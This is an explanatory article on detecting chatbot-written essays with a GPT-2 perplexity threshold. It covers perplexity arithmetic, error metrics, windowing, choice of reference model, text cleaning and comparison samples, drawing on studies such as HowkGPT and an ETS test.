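# Detecting chatbot-written essays with a perplexity threshold

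## What perplexity measures and why chatbot essays tend to score low

A perplexity-threshold detector is a simple tool for judging whether a chatbot such as ChatGPT wrote an essay. It runs the essay through a language model, a program that estimates how likely each possible next word is given the words before it, and uses those estimates to compute a single number called the essay's perplexity. Perplexity is low when the model assigned high probability to the words that came next. If it falls below a set threshold, the detector flags the essay as chatbot-written. The scoring model, called the reference language model, is usually not the model that might have written the essay. A common choice is GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which anyone can download and run.

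Perplexity comes from information theory. Language researchers mostly use it to compare models, by scoring one text with several models and seeing which gives the lowest perplexity. Detectors instead use one model to score and compare different texts.

### From token probabilities to one number

Language models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to one. To generate text, software picks a token from that distribution, appends it and repeats the step. To score an essay, the detector looks up the probability that the model gave to each token already there.

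The loss of a text is the average negative natural logarithm of those probabilities, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss. For a text with N scored tokens:

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(token | earlier tokens))

The logarithm turns a product of many small probabilities into a sum, dividing by N makes texts of different lengths comparable, and the exponential undoes the logarithm.

Take an essay that opens "Schools should teach children chess". The word "Schools" has nothing before it, so it serves only as context and leaves four tokens to score. With invented probabilities, the sum looks like this:

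| Token | Probability | −log p |
|---|---|---|
| should | 1/4 | 1.39 |
| teach | 1/8 | 2.08 |
| children | 1/2 | 0.69 |
| chess | 1/64 | 4.16 |

The last column adds up to 8.32. Dividing by four gives a loss of 2.08, so the perplexity is exp(2.08), or 8. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens at each step. The lowest possible perplexity is 1, which occurs when the model gives every token in the text a probability of 1.

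Half of the total loss in this example comes from "chess". If the writer had used "how", which had a probability of 1/4, the perplexity would have been 4. Vasilatos, Alam and colleagues (2023) give a real example in *HowkGPT*, a tool that scores university homework with GPT-2. When they replaced ChatGPT's "responsibly" with the unlikely synonym "trustworthily", the perplexity of the passage rose 3.2 times. One word can have such a large effect only in a short text. In an essay of 500 tokens, changing "how" to "chess" would raise perplexity by about 0.6 per cent, provided the later tokens kept their probabilities. An essay therefore scores low when nearly all of it is predictable.

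A perplexity score depends on both the text and the model used to calculate it. Models split text into tokens differently, and Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, part of the documentation for a widely used software library, warns that this directly affects the score. Scores from two reference models are therefore not directly comparable. GPT-2 can process at most 1,024 tokens at once, so longer essays have to be split into windows for scoring.

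### Counting a detector's mistakes

Throughout, "positive" means chatbot-written, so a false positive is a human-written essay that the detector flags. Suppose someone tries out a threshold on 300 essays of known origin and gets these counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot essays | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Human essays | 10 | 190 | 200 |

The true positive rate is the share of chatbot essays that the detector flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80 per cent. The false positive rate is the share of human essays that it wrongly flags, here 10 out of 200, or 5 per cent. The false negative rate is the share of chatbot essays that it misses, here 20 out of 100, or 20 per cent.

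Raising the threshold flags more chatbot essays but also more human ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate at each threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a random chatbot essay has a lower perplexity than a random human one. For example, if two chatbot essays score 12 and 18 and three human essays score 15, 30 and 40, the chatbot essay scores lower in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and anything below 0.5 means that chatbot essays tend to score higher than human ones.

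*Test Security in Remote Testing Age* (Hao and Fauss, 2024) also uses the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the false positive and false negative rates are equal. In the example it must be between 5 and 20 per cent, because raising the threshold would increase one rate and decrease the other until they met. Hao and Fauss work at ETS, which runs the TOEFL and GRE tests. A GPT-2 perplexity threshold alone separated ChatGPT's essays from test-takers' essays almost perfectly there.

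F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of flags that are right (80 of 90, or 89 per cent) and the share of chatbot essays caught (80 per cent). Here it is 0.84. Unlike the other measures, F1 depends on the mix of human and chatbot essays in the test. With 2,000 human essays instead of 200, the same detector, with the same catch rate and false-alarm rate, would raise 100 false alarms and its F1 would drop to 0.57.

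A weakness of AUC is that it averages over every threshold, including many that no teacher could defend. Fraser, Dawkins and Kiritchenko (2024) note in their survey, *Detecting AI-Generated Text*, that some researchers therefore fix a low false positive rate and report the true positive rate at that level.

### Why chatbot text is predictable

Part of the answer lies in how software picks the next token. Drawing from the model's full distribution sounds natural but works badly, because tens of thousands of unlikely tokens together carry enough probability to derail a text. Most systems therefore draw from the top of the distribution. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, measured what this does to perplexity. They had the large version of GPT-2 continue the openings of web documents, in passages of up to 200 tokens, and then scored the results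 with the same model:

| Source of the text | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Always the most probable token | 1.50 |
| Draws from the 40 most probable tokens, at temperature 0.7 | 3.48 |
| Draws from the 40 most probable tokens | 6.88 |
| Human writers | 12.38 |
| Draws from the smallest set of tokens holding 95% of the probability | 13.13 |
| Draws from the full distribution | 22.73 |

Setting the temperature below 1 shifts probability towards tokens that are already likely. Human writing falls in the middle of the table. People rarely write several highly predictable words in a row, and Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that this is a lasting feature of language because speakers avoid stating the obvious and so have little reason to write the most probable text.

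Two of the methods in the table produce machine text with perplexity as high as that of human text or higher, so whether machine text has low perplexity depends on how it is sampled. If chatbots were plain next-word predictors with sampling settings that allow many unlikely words, a threshold might do little to separate their essays from human ones.

To make a chatbot, developers take a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and train it further on sample answers and on people's preferences between answers. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, compared base and tuned versions of Meta's Llama models by their "branching factor", the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step. Tuning cut it by a factor of two to five overall, and by as much as ten at the start of an answer, from 12 to 1.2. The branching factor is closely related to perplexity,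 since a long text sampled from a model has, under that same model, a perplexity near its branching factor. Sampling settings also matter less for tuned models because there are so few plausible tokens left to exclude.

Human taste may be one cause of chatbot essays' low perplexity. Annotators tend to prefer answers that base models rate as more probable, even when the answers are equally correct, according to work by Zhang and colleagues summarised in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026). GPT-2 is a base model, so training a chatbot towards such preferences should push its prose towards text that GPT-2 predicts well.

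Tests with detectors also suggest that tuning narrows a model's output. Xu and Zubiaga (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability*, tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on human preferences and found its output longer, more repetitive and easier to detect. In *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025), a detector trained on patterns of word-by-word surprise reached 97.33 per cent accuracy on a base model's text and 100 per cent on some of its tuned variants. The gap is small, and accuracy on the base model was already high. The narrowing does not always occur. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* also reports that, depending on the model and the data, output can be more varied than the text it should match.

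This explanation assumes that perplexity is calculated from the chatbot's own probabilities, which outsiders usually cannot see. Vasilatos and colleagues therefore used GPT-2 instead, and ChatGPT's answers still scored comparatively low. Using another model works because language models train on overlapping material, mostly web text, and learn similar regularities.

Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues (2023), in *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, tested 23 scoring models on text from 15 generators. Their detector compares the likelihood of a passage with that of slightly altered copies, so its results do not carry over directly to a plain perplexity threshold. On ChatGPT's text, a model with 125 million parameters reached an AUC of 0.81, while a model from the same family about fifty times larger reached only 0.58. Plain likelihoods also separated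 the texts better with the small model, which gave generated text a clearly higher likelihood than human text. The large model mostly gave the two similar likelihoods or gave human text the higher one, because it had learned to predict human writing well too. An old, small reference model, even if used as a stopgap, may therefore have an advantage over a larger one.

There is more direct evidence that chatbots resemble one another, though researchers dispute how much. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to open-ended requests and found that the most similar answers often came from different models. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that any two answers to the same prompt will look alike. Even among pairs that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32 per cent passed the original study's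 similarity cut-off. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some effect remains, but nobody had measured how similar people's answers to the same prompts would be. This matters for essays because students answering the same question will also share vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues do not deny that models' answers are concentrated. When they asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5 per cent of the answers involved a river.

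Text from diffusion language models does not always score low. These models refine a whole passage over several rounds instead of writing strictly from left to right. In *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025), human abstracts had a mean perplexity of 43.03. Paraphrases by a conventional Llama model averaged 18.37, while those by LLaDA, a diffusion model, averaged 44.62, too close to the human mean for a threshold to separate them. The task mattered as much as the type of model. When LLaDA wrote abstracts from scratch, its average fell to 17.26, lower than Llama's 25.27.

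### From GLTR to GPTZero

*GLTR*, the "Giant Language model Test Room" (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019), popularised the idea of showing readers how predictable a text is. It is based on the assumption that generators choose mainly high-probability words. At each position, the tool ranks all possible words by probability and colours the actual word green if it is in the top 10, yellow if in the top 100, red if in the top 1,000 and purple if lower. Generated passages come out mostly green and yellow, while human prose has more red and purple. When scored with a small GPT-2, human texts used words from outside the top 100 about 2.4 times as often as generated texts.

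GLTR left the verdict to the reader. In a trial with 35 students, accuracy rose from 54 per cent without the colours to 72 per cent with them. Every student saw the coloured texts second, after a short tutorial, so practice may account for some of the gain. Gehrmann and colleagues also tried automatic classification on a small set of articles. The average probability of the words, which is closely related to perplexity, gave an AUC of 0.71, with wide variation between sources. The distribution over the four colour bands gave 0.87, because it kept useful information that the average had lost.

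GPTZero, a detector released in January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT appeared, paired perplexity with "burstiness", the amount by which perplexity varies over a document. Its creator, Edward Tian, was then a final-year computer science student at Princeton. The reasoning was that a person may follow a plain sentence with an odd one, while a model's sentences vary less in perplexity. A simple way to measure burstiness would be to compute the standard deviation of perplexity across sentences. Tian told Tech & Learning's *What is GPTZero?* that the tool caught ChatGPT's work more than 98 per cent of the time, but this true positive rate means little without the false positive rate.

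In *Perplexity, burstiness, and statistical AI detection*, Tian suggested as a rule of thumb that a text with a perplexity above 85 was more likely than not written by a human, but added that no absolute scale exists. The caveat deserves more weight than the rule because human text can score well below 85. The human web text that Holtzman and colleagues scored had a perplexity of 12.38, and the human abstracts in the diffusion study averaged 43.03.

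GPTZero stopped using perplexity and burstiness in autumn 2023, according to its help page *How do I interpret burstiness or perplexity?*, last updated in July 2026. Xu and Zubiaga were still explaining GPTZero in terms of both measures in 2025. *GPTZero*, the company's technical report (Adam, Cui and colleagues, 2026), describes the current product as a deep-learning classifier that sorts documents into human, AI and mixed. Its training data include 234,000 essays and about 16 million news texts.

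A trained classifier learns from labelled examples which features distinguish human writing from chatbot writing. A zero-shot detector, such as a perplexity threshold, uses a statistic taken directly from a language model and learns no features. The term "zero-shot" is slightly misleading, as Fraser and colleagues point out, because somebody still has to choose the cut-off, and choosing it well requires human and chatbot texts of known origin. But the user can set the cut-off to keep false positives rare and can see exactly what the score means.

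Simple detectors can miss many chatbot essays. Adam and colleagues tested several detectors on 1,000 human essays and 1,000 by recent chatbots, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The best zero-shot detector, Binoculars, compares the predictions of two language models. With the false positive rate set at 1 per cent, it caught 41.9 per cent of the chatbot essays, despite an AUC of 0.835. GPTZero caught 99.7 per cent with a false positive rate below 1 per cent. The company was testing its own product, but two rival trained classifiers also caught more than 99 per cent. Adam and colleagues attribute the zero-shot detectors' weakness to the ageing models that compute their scores. The same concern applies to GPT-2, though they did not test a plain perplexity threshold.

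## Computing the perplexity of an essay

A detector computes an essay's perplexity in five steps. It cleans the text, splits it into tokens, runs the tokens through the reference model, averages the losses, and takes the exponential of the average. Two people who follow these steps with the same essay can easily get different scores because most of the steps leave choices open.

The tokenizer, which splits the text into tokens, must be the one that came with the reference model, because the model assigns probabilities only to tokens in its own vocabulary. One pass through the model then gives the probabilities for every position in the text.

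### Long essays and overlapping windows

GPT-2 can process at most 1,024 tokens in one window, or roughly 750 words of English. A typical GRE essay is about 500 words long, according to Zhong, Hao and colleagues in *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment* (2024), so it fits into one window, but a term paper is too long.

One way around the limit is to split the essay into separate blocks of 1,024 tokens and score each block alone. The model then has to predict the start of every block without the preceding text, even if the block begins mid-sentence. The first tokens in a block usually get larger losses than they would with that text, so the perplexity is too high.

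Overlapping windows reduce the problem. Suppose an essay has 1,300 tokens and each window starts 512 tokens after the previous one. The first window covers tokens 1 to 1,024, and the detector scores all of them except the first, which has no context. The second window covers tokens 513 to 1,300. The detector has already scored tokens 513 to 1,024, so it uses them only as context and scores tokens 1,025 to 1,300. Every token scored in the second window therefore has at least 512 tokens of context. In code, the programmer labels the context tokens −100 so that the software leaves them out of the loss.

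Hugging Face used a large version of GPT-2 to compute the perplexity of a collection of Wikipedia articles in two ways. Splitting the text into separate blocks gave a perplexity of 19.44, and using overlapping windows that moved forward 512 tokens at a time gave 16.44. Moving forward one token at a time would give every token the longest possible context, but would require a separate pass through the model for each token.

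### A worked example from HowkGPT

Vasilatos and colleagues print the intermediate numbers for ChatGPT's answer to a homework question about cyber-threats. Most of their texts were shorter than 1,024 tokens, so they cut the window to 64 tokens and the step to 32 to make the procedure run through several windows. The answer has 228 tokens:

| Window | Tokens scored | Number scored | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
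| 1–64 | 1–64 | 64 | 2.338 |
| 33–96 | 65–96 | 32 | 1.938 |
| 65–128 | 97–128 | 32 | 2.774 |
| 97–160 | 129–160 | 32 | 2.904 |
| 129–192 | 161–192 | 32 | 2.399 |
| 161–224 | 193–224 | 32 | 2.600 |
| 193–228 | 225–228 | 4 | 1.898 |

Each loss is an average over the tokens scored in that window. The second window, with a loss of 1.938, adds stock phrases about passwords, credit card numbers and fraudulent email.

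The algorithm in the paper takes a plain average of the window losses. Here that is 2.407, which gives a perplexity of 11.1. But a plain average gives the last four tokens ("in the location" and a full stop) as much weight as the first 64. Weighting each loss by the number of tokens behind it corrects this:

(64 × 2.338 + 32 × (1.938 + 2.774 + 2.904 + 2.399 + 2.600) + 4 × 1.898) / 228 = 2.460

The perplexity is then exp(2.460), or 11.7. Strictly, the first window scores only 63 tokens, because nothing precedes its first token, but this does not change the rounded result. Hugging Face's code also weights by token count, as the definition of perplexity requires.

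The two results are close because the last window happened to have a typical loss. If ChatGPT had ended on an odd phrase and that window's loss had been 5, the plain average would have given a perplexity of 17.3 and the weighted average 12.4. HowkGPT's cut-offs mostly lie near 20, so an error of that size could change how a borderline answer is classified. Averaging the windows' perplexities instead of their losses is another mistake, which gives 11.8 here instead of 11.1 because the exponential magnifies high losses.

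A student's answer to the same question has 825 tokens, split into 25 windows. The paper gives the losses for the first three and last three windows: 3.201, 3.140, 3.313, 4.256, 3.180 and 3.799. All six are higher than ChatGPT's highest loss, 2.904. The token-weighted perplexity of these six windows is about 31, but the perplexity of the whole answer could be higher or lower, depending on the other 19.

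The pseudocode in the paper does not match its table. In the pseudocode, the window moves forward by its full length each time, while in the table it moves by half its length. The pseudocode also defines a step length that it never uses. Anyone who followed it literally would score ChatGPT's answer in four separate blocks, three of 64 tokens and one of 36, and would probably get a higher perplexity. Vasilatos and colleagues argue for overlapping windows in the text, so the full-length step is probably a misprint.

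With GPT-2's full window instead of the short one, each answer would fit into a single pass and later tokens would have much more context, so both perplexities would probably be lower.

### Choosing the reference model

Most chatbots' own probabilities are unavailable, so Zhong and colleagues used GPT-2 to score essays from ten language models on a single scale. They describe the result as a relative measure of how likely GPT-2 would have been to generate each essay. Hao (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, still used GPT-2 to score essays by models up to GPT-5. Both studies fed perplexity into trained classifiers together with other features. Hao's features included the lowest, highest and median perplexity of an essay's sentences. The accuracy of these classifiers therefore does not directly show how well a single perplexity threshold would work.

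Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026), in *Detecting the Machine*, tested perplexity alone with five reference models. They scored answers to questions, written by people and by either ChatGPT or Mistral-7B, an open model, using a 512-token window and a step of 256. The medians below are for the ChatGPT comparison:

| Reference model | Parameters | Human median | ChatGPT median | AUC, ChatGPT | AUC, Mistral |
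|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117 million | 44.31 | 11.35 | 0.910 | 0.907 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 345 million | 33.09 | 8.17 | 0.905 | 0.928 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 26.42 | 6.38 | 0.892 | 0.931 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 125 million | 46.52 | 11.20 | 0.917 | 0.897 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 1.3 billion | 26.82 | 6.38 | 0.900 | 0.926 |

The choice of reference model hardly affected how well perplexity separated the two groups, but it changed the scores a great deal. Under GPT-2 Small, a threshold of 27 lies about midway between the two medians. Under GPT-2 XL, the same threshold would flag more than half of the human answers, since their median is 26.42. A full description of a detector's reference model therefore includes which size of GPT-2 it uses.

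The larger models did slightly worse on ChatGPT's answers and slightly better on Mistral's. Size mattered much less here than it did when Mireshghallah and colleagues compared passages with altered copies. With that method, a 6-billion-parameter model had an AUC of only 0.45 on ChatGPT's text.

Among larger models the choice can matter more. Jiang, Schwab and Li (2026), in *SPADE*, tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on two public collections of human and machine text. Their simplest score was the average log probability per token, which ranks texts exactly as perplexity does. These are the results on EvoBench, one of the collections:

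| Reference model | AUC | Machine texts caught at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (2025) | 0.820 | 49.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 0.754 | 36.9% |
| Falcon-7B (2023) | 0.720 | 29.1% |

The newest model did best, which is evidence against a general rule that older reference models are better. On the other collection, RAID, the three AUCs lay between 0.749 and 0.781, and all three models detected only about 8 per cent of machine texts at the same false positive rate. Binoculars, the detector that compares two models' predictions, showed the opposite pattern on EvoBench, with an AUC of 0.732 using Qwen3-8B and 0.860 using Llama-3.1-8B. The best reference model for one kind of score may therefore be a poor choice for another.

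Sometimes no reference model separates human and machine texts well. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) scored 2,000 human and 2,000 machine texts with five models in *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood*. The best AUC for plain log-likelihood was only 0.54. With Falcon-7B it was 0.43, so the machine texts tended to have higher perplexity than the human ones.

Tang and colleagues also show that a tuned version of a model can behave differently from the base version. Their own detector measures how much the earlier text raises each token's probability, compared with the increase expected under the model's own predictions. When they replaced Falcon-7B with its instruction-tuned version, the average score of human texts rose from 0.06 to 1.49, closer to the average for machine texts, which stayed near 4.6. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) describes a detector that measures how perplexity changes when the text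 is shuffled. Replacing GPT-Neo with GPT-2 raised its false positive rate by about six percentage points. Neither detector uses a plain perplexity threshold, but in both cases changing only the model moved human texts towards being misclassified as machine-written.

### Truncation and the essay question

Some detectors score only the beginning of a text, which avoids windows and saves time. This also changes the score, because the opening tokens have the least context and make up a larger share of a shortened essay. When Tang and colleagues cut the same texts to their first 64, 128 and 256 tokens, keeping more of the text did not always improve detection. The AUC of log-likelihood rose from 0.65 to 0.72 and then 0.77 on HART, a collection that includes essays, but fell slightly on DetectRL-X, another collection, from 0.62 to 0.60 and then 0.58.

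A detector can also place the essay question before the essay, as context that it does not score. A chatbot writes its essay with the question in its context, so including the question should bring the reference model's predictions closer to the chatbot's. It should also make words that a student borrowed from the question more predictable. Whether including the question improves detection depends on which kind of essay's perplexity falls more.

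Taguchi, Gu and Sakurai (2024), in *The Impact of Prompts on Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Text*, used GPT-2 XL to score human texts and summaries by a Llama 2 chatbot. Log-likelihood had an AUC of 0.474 without the chatbot's instructions and 0.998 with them. This near-perfect result does not carry over to essays, because they supplied the instructions only for the machine texts, and those instructions contained the whole passage that the chatbot had to summarise. A teacher does not know in advance which essays came from a chatbot and would have to supply the question for all of them.

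Jiang and colleagues made a fairer comparison by putting the same instruction, "Make this text more formal and professional:", in front of every text. They measured how much the instruction raised the probability of each text. This difference separated human from machine writing better than the plain loss did under all three of their reference models. However, it is a different score from perplexity, and they used a generic instruction rather than an essay question. Their result is a reason to test the essay question as context, but a detector that uses it needs a threshold set with the question included.

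### Cleaning the text

Essays come with names, dates, headings, page numbers and lists of references. The detector's user has to decide which of these to include as part of the essay, and this decision can change the score more than the choice of step does.

Quoting a famous passage can lower an essay's perplexity even if the student's own sentences stay the same. Suppose a student writes 500 tokens with a loss of 3.0, which is a perplexity of about 20, and adds a famous passage of 100 tokens. GPT-2 was trained on web pages and may have seen the passage many times, so suppose its loss on the passage is only 0.5. The loss of the whole essay is then (500 × 3.0 + 100 × 0.5) / 600, or 2.58, and the perplexity falls to about 13. Removing long quotations avoids this, but the words after each gap lose their context.

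Lists and headings have less obvious effects on perplexity. Once a list has reached "3.", the next number is almost certain to be "4." A heading may be hard to predict because it introduces a new subject, but it may also make the words after it easier to predict. Vasilatos and colleagues suspected that bulleted text and special characters have "peculiar effects" on perplexity and left the question to later work. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) also treats formatting as something that can distort scores based on a single model's likelihoods.

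Even formatting differences that readers don't notice can affect an essay's perplexity. GPT-2's tokenizer splits "don't" into two tokens if the apostrophe is straight, but four if it is the curly apostrophe that word processors insert. Text copied from a PDF may have a line break in the middle of every sentence, and each break is another token for the model to predict. If the human essays in a comparison sample come from PDFs and the chatbot essays come from a chat window, a threshold may partly separate the essays by file format instead of by who wrote them.

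Typing errors usually raise perplexity, since a misspelt word tends to break into several unlikely tokens. For example, if a 500-token essay has a mean loss of 2.8 per token, and ten misspellings each add one token and 8 to the total loss, the perplexity rises from 16.4 to 18.2. Correcting the spelling before scoring would reverse this and bring a careless student's essay closer to the threshold, so the user should either correct every essay, including those in the comparison sample, or correct none.

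Small edits can also have large effects on other detectors, though not always in the same direction. At a 5 per cent false positive rate, the detector by Tang and colleagues caught 66 per cent of unaltered machine texts in DetectRL-X, 31 per cent after they inserted stray characters and 21 per cent after they deleted characters. When they inserted zero-width characters, which readers cannot see, it caught 74 per cent. Zero-width spaces had the opposite effect on SPADE, the trained detector by Jiang and colleagues. With Llama-3.1-8B as its base, its catch rate on RAID fell from 92.1 to 22.7 per cent. Stripping invisible characters before scoring is a simple precaution that leaves the student's words unchanged.

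A threshold is valid only for the settings used to choose it. These include the exact reference model and tokenizer, the window and step, the averaging method, any truncation or added context, and the text-cleaning rules. For example, Tang and colleagues chose a loss of 1.69 on Falcon-7B, or a perplexity of about 5.4, as a cut-off that would flag about 5 per cent of human texts. That cut-off would miss the ChatGPT answer in HowkGPT's example, which had a perplexity of 11.7 under GPT-2. Anyone who changes a setting has to score the comparison sample again and choose a new threshold.

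## Comparing human and chatbot essays

A perplexity score means little without other scores to compare it with, so a detector needs a comparison sample, a set of human and chatbot essays of known origin. Hao and Fauss call it a "contrast sample" and argue that a detector has no clear error rates without one. A false positive rate is measured on a particular group of human essays, so a detector with a rate of 1 per cent in one group may have a quite different rate in another.

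### What a comparison sample has to match

Ideally, the human and chatbot essays differ only in who wrote them. Both should answer the same questions, because the subject affects perplexity. Vasilatos and colleagues found that answers containing mathematics or program code have low perplexity under GPT-2 whether a student or ChatGPT wrote them. If the human essays were personal reflections and the chatbot essays were programming exercises, a threshold might separate them by subject rather than authorship.

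An essay's length affects its perplexity because the opening tokens usually have the highest losses. Suppose a writer's first 50 tokens have an average loss of 4.0 and all later tokens average 3.0. A 200-token essay by this writer has a perplexity of about 26, and a 600-token essay about 22, although the writing is equally predictable. Chatbot answers tend to be longer than human ones, so a detector can seem more accurate than it is when the sample isn't matched for length. Baidya and colleagues therefore paired each human answer with a chatbot answer within 20 per cent of its word count.

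Chatbots do not always write to the requested length. For *Detection of AI-generated Essays in Writing Assessments*, Yan, Fauss and colleagues (2023) told GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to write at least 500 words. Its essays averaged 364 words (standard deviation 148), while the human essays averaged 340 (standard deviation 85).

The human essays should also predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of November 2022. In a later sample, a chatbot may have written some of the "human" essays. If it wrote 40 out of 2,000, a detector that correctly flagged all 40 would appear to have a false positive rate of at least 2 per cent. Lowering the threshold to remove these apparent false positives would cause the detector to miss real chatbot essays.

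For *ArguGPT*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) collected 4,115 human essays and 4,038 essays by seven GPT models, matched by question and roughly by length and writing level. Most of the human essays came from two collections of learners' writing published in 2005 and 2013, before chatbots could have written them. The researchers cleaned both groups in the same way, standardising spaces, line breaks and apostrophes, and deleted sentences beginning "As an AI model". They also corrected missing capitals, which makes the formatting consistent but removes some of the mistakes that distinguish human writing.

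Testing organisations are well placed to build samples of human and chatbot essays on the same question. Hao points out that their questions are fixed and that they hold many authentic human answers. A teacher who sets a new question every year has no old essays on it. Essays written under supervision could provide human samples, but students write differently in an exam hall than at home.

### The ETS study

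Hao and Fauss reported the main test of a plain perplexity threshold on essays in a 2024 book chapter. They randomly sampled 2,000 essays that test-takers had written on two questions from an unnamed high-stakes test, and had ChatGPT write 200 essays on each question. The essays averaged between 400 and 600 words.

Hao and Fauss asked ChatGPT to include some typing and grammar errors, to imitate the changes a person might make before handing in the text. This should have made the essays harder to detect, because errors usually raise perplexity. They do not report how many errors ChatGPT added. Yan and colleagues had controlled this more closely in their GPT-3 study by using software to introduce typos at a rate of 2 per cent, about the share of misspelt words in a GRE essay by a native speaker who scores 3 out of 6. However, they tested trained classifiers, not a perplexity threshold.

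The human essays had a much wider range of perplexities under GPT-2 than ChatGPT's essays did. Applying a threshold to these scores gave what Hao and Fauss call an "almost perfect ROC". The scores separated human from ChatGPT writing less well when they tested single sentences and short extracts.

Hao and Fauss don't state the AUC, the average perplexities or a recommended cut-off. They show their results in two plots, which aren't precise enough to distinguish an AUC of 0.99 from one of 0.999. They also don't say when the test-takers wrote their essays, so ChatGPT may have written some of the "human" ones. It probably didn't write many, because the ROC curve could not have been almost perfect if it had.

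The human sample is large enough to measure a low false positive rate. If a threshold fixed in advance flagged none of 2,000 human essays, the true rate for essays of that kind would be below about 0.15 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. If it flagged none of only 200, the upper limit would be about 1.5 per cent.

The 400 ChatGPT essays may be less informative than a more varied sample of the same size. *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025) found that giving a model the same essay task several times produced very similar essays, so the researchers reworded the task to get more variety. Some of the narrowness in the ETS plot may therefore come from asking the same chatbot the same two questions 200 times each, whereas students word their requests in many different ways.

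### Why human essays vary more

Many people wrote the 2,000 human essays, and one chatbot wrote the other 400. People differ in how many mistakes they make, which words they know and what they choose to write about, and each of these affects perplexity.

Mistakes are the easiest difference to measure. Zhong and colleagues ran human and chatbot GRE essays through ETS's automatic scoring program, which gives more negative values for more errors. For mechanics, which includes punctuation and capitalisation, the human essays averaged −0.103, while the averages for ten language models ranged from −0.050 to −0.010. The human essays also had more usage errors, such as missing articles. The difference in grammar was small, and two of the models did no better than the test-takers.

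Spelling probably explains only a small part of the gap in perplexity. A 2 per cent misspelling rate means about ten misspelt words in a 500-word essay, and in the earlier invented example ten misspellings raised perplexity by only about a tenth. By contrast, median human perplexity in the question-and-answer data of Baidya and colleagues was nearly four times ChatGPT's.

James Zou, a computer scientist who has studied detectors, told Optics & Photonics News that common English words produce low perplexity and more elaborate words produce higher perplexity. Liu and colleagues found that learners with high marks used more advanced verbs than those with low or middling marks. The high scorers also matched or exceeded GPT-3.5-turbo, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time, on many measures of vocabulary.

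More skilled writers do not necessarily have higher perplexities, because they make fewer mistakes, which lowers the score, but may choose less common words, which raises it. A weak writer can score high because of misspellings or low because of simple, familiar phrases. Yan and colleagues note that an essay full of spelling mistakes is almost certainly human, but that clean, well-organised writing is weaker evidence of a chatbot.

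Writers answering the same question still choose their own examples. One GRE question used by Zhong and colleagues is whether one must study a society's major cities to understand it. One test-taker might write about ancient Rome and another about a grandmother's village. Names and private details are hard for GPT-2 to predict. The English teachers in the study by Liu and colleagues saw personal experience as a sign of human writing and said the machine essays avoided it.

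The machine essays also used stock phrases more often. Liu and colleagues counted "I believe that" 2,056 times in 3,338 machine essays, but only 207 times in 3,415 human ones. This repetition helps keep chatbot perplexities low and close together, but perplexity also depends on the model and its settings. Yan and colleagues used GPT-3 at a temperature of 1.2, which makes unlikely words more common, and some of its essays broke down into nonsense or random symbols. A model used this way would not reliably produce the low, closely grouped scores that a detector could use to identify its essays.

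### Why the tails matter more than the averages

A detector's false positives are the human essays with the lowest perplexities, and the chatbot essays it misses are those with the highest. The average perplexity of each group does not show how many such essays there are.

Suppose the threshold is 15 and human perplexities follow a bell curve with a mean of 30. If the standard deviation is 5, the threshold lies three standard deviations below the mean and flags about 1 human essay in 1,000. If the standard deviation is 10, it flags about 67 in 1,000. The difference between the average human and chatbot perplexities is the same in both cases, so it isn't enough to determine how many human essays are flagged.

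In *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts* (2023), ChatGPT's answers had low, closely clustered perplexities, while human answers had a long tail of high ones. Those high scores raise the human average, but people who score low can still be flagged. If nine human essays score 20 and one scores 120, their average is 30, but a detector that flags essays below 25 would flag nine of them. If all ten scored 30, the average would be the same and the detector would flag none.

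That study introduced HC3, the collection of human and ChatGPT answers that Baidya and colleagues later scored with GPT-2 Small. The AUC was only 0.910, so the human answer has the lower perplexity in about 9 per cent of random pairs of one human and one ChatGPT answer. Scores can therefore overlap considerably even when the medians are far apart, as they were here. About 70 per cent of the questions came from Reddit, so these figures cannot be used as an error rate for student essays.

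A detector with a high AUC can also miss most chatbot text at a low false positive rate. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) includes tests on single sentences from essays. One score, log-rank, uses each word's position in the reference model's list of likely words instead of the word's probability. On sentences by the chatbot ChatGLM, log-rank had an AUC of 0.894 but caught only 29 per cent of them at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. Across six models, it caught 10.9 per cent at that rate, and plain likelihood, which ranks texts as perplexity does, caught 10.7 per cent. Whole essays give a detector much more text to analyse, but *Beyond Easy Wins* (2025) also reports cases in which detectors with similar AUCs perform differently at low false positive rates.

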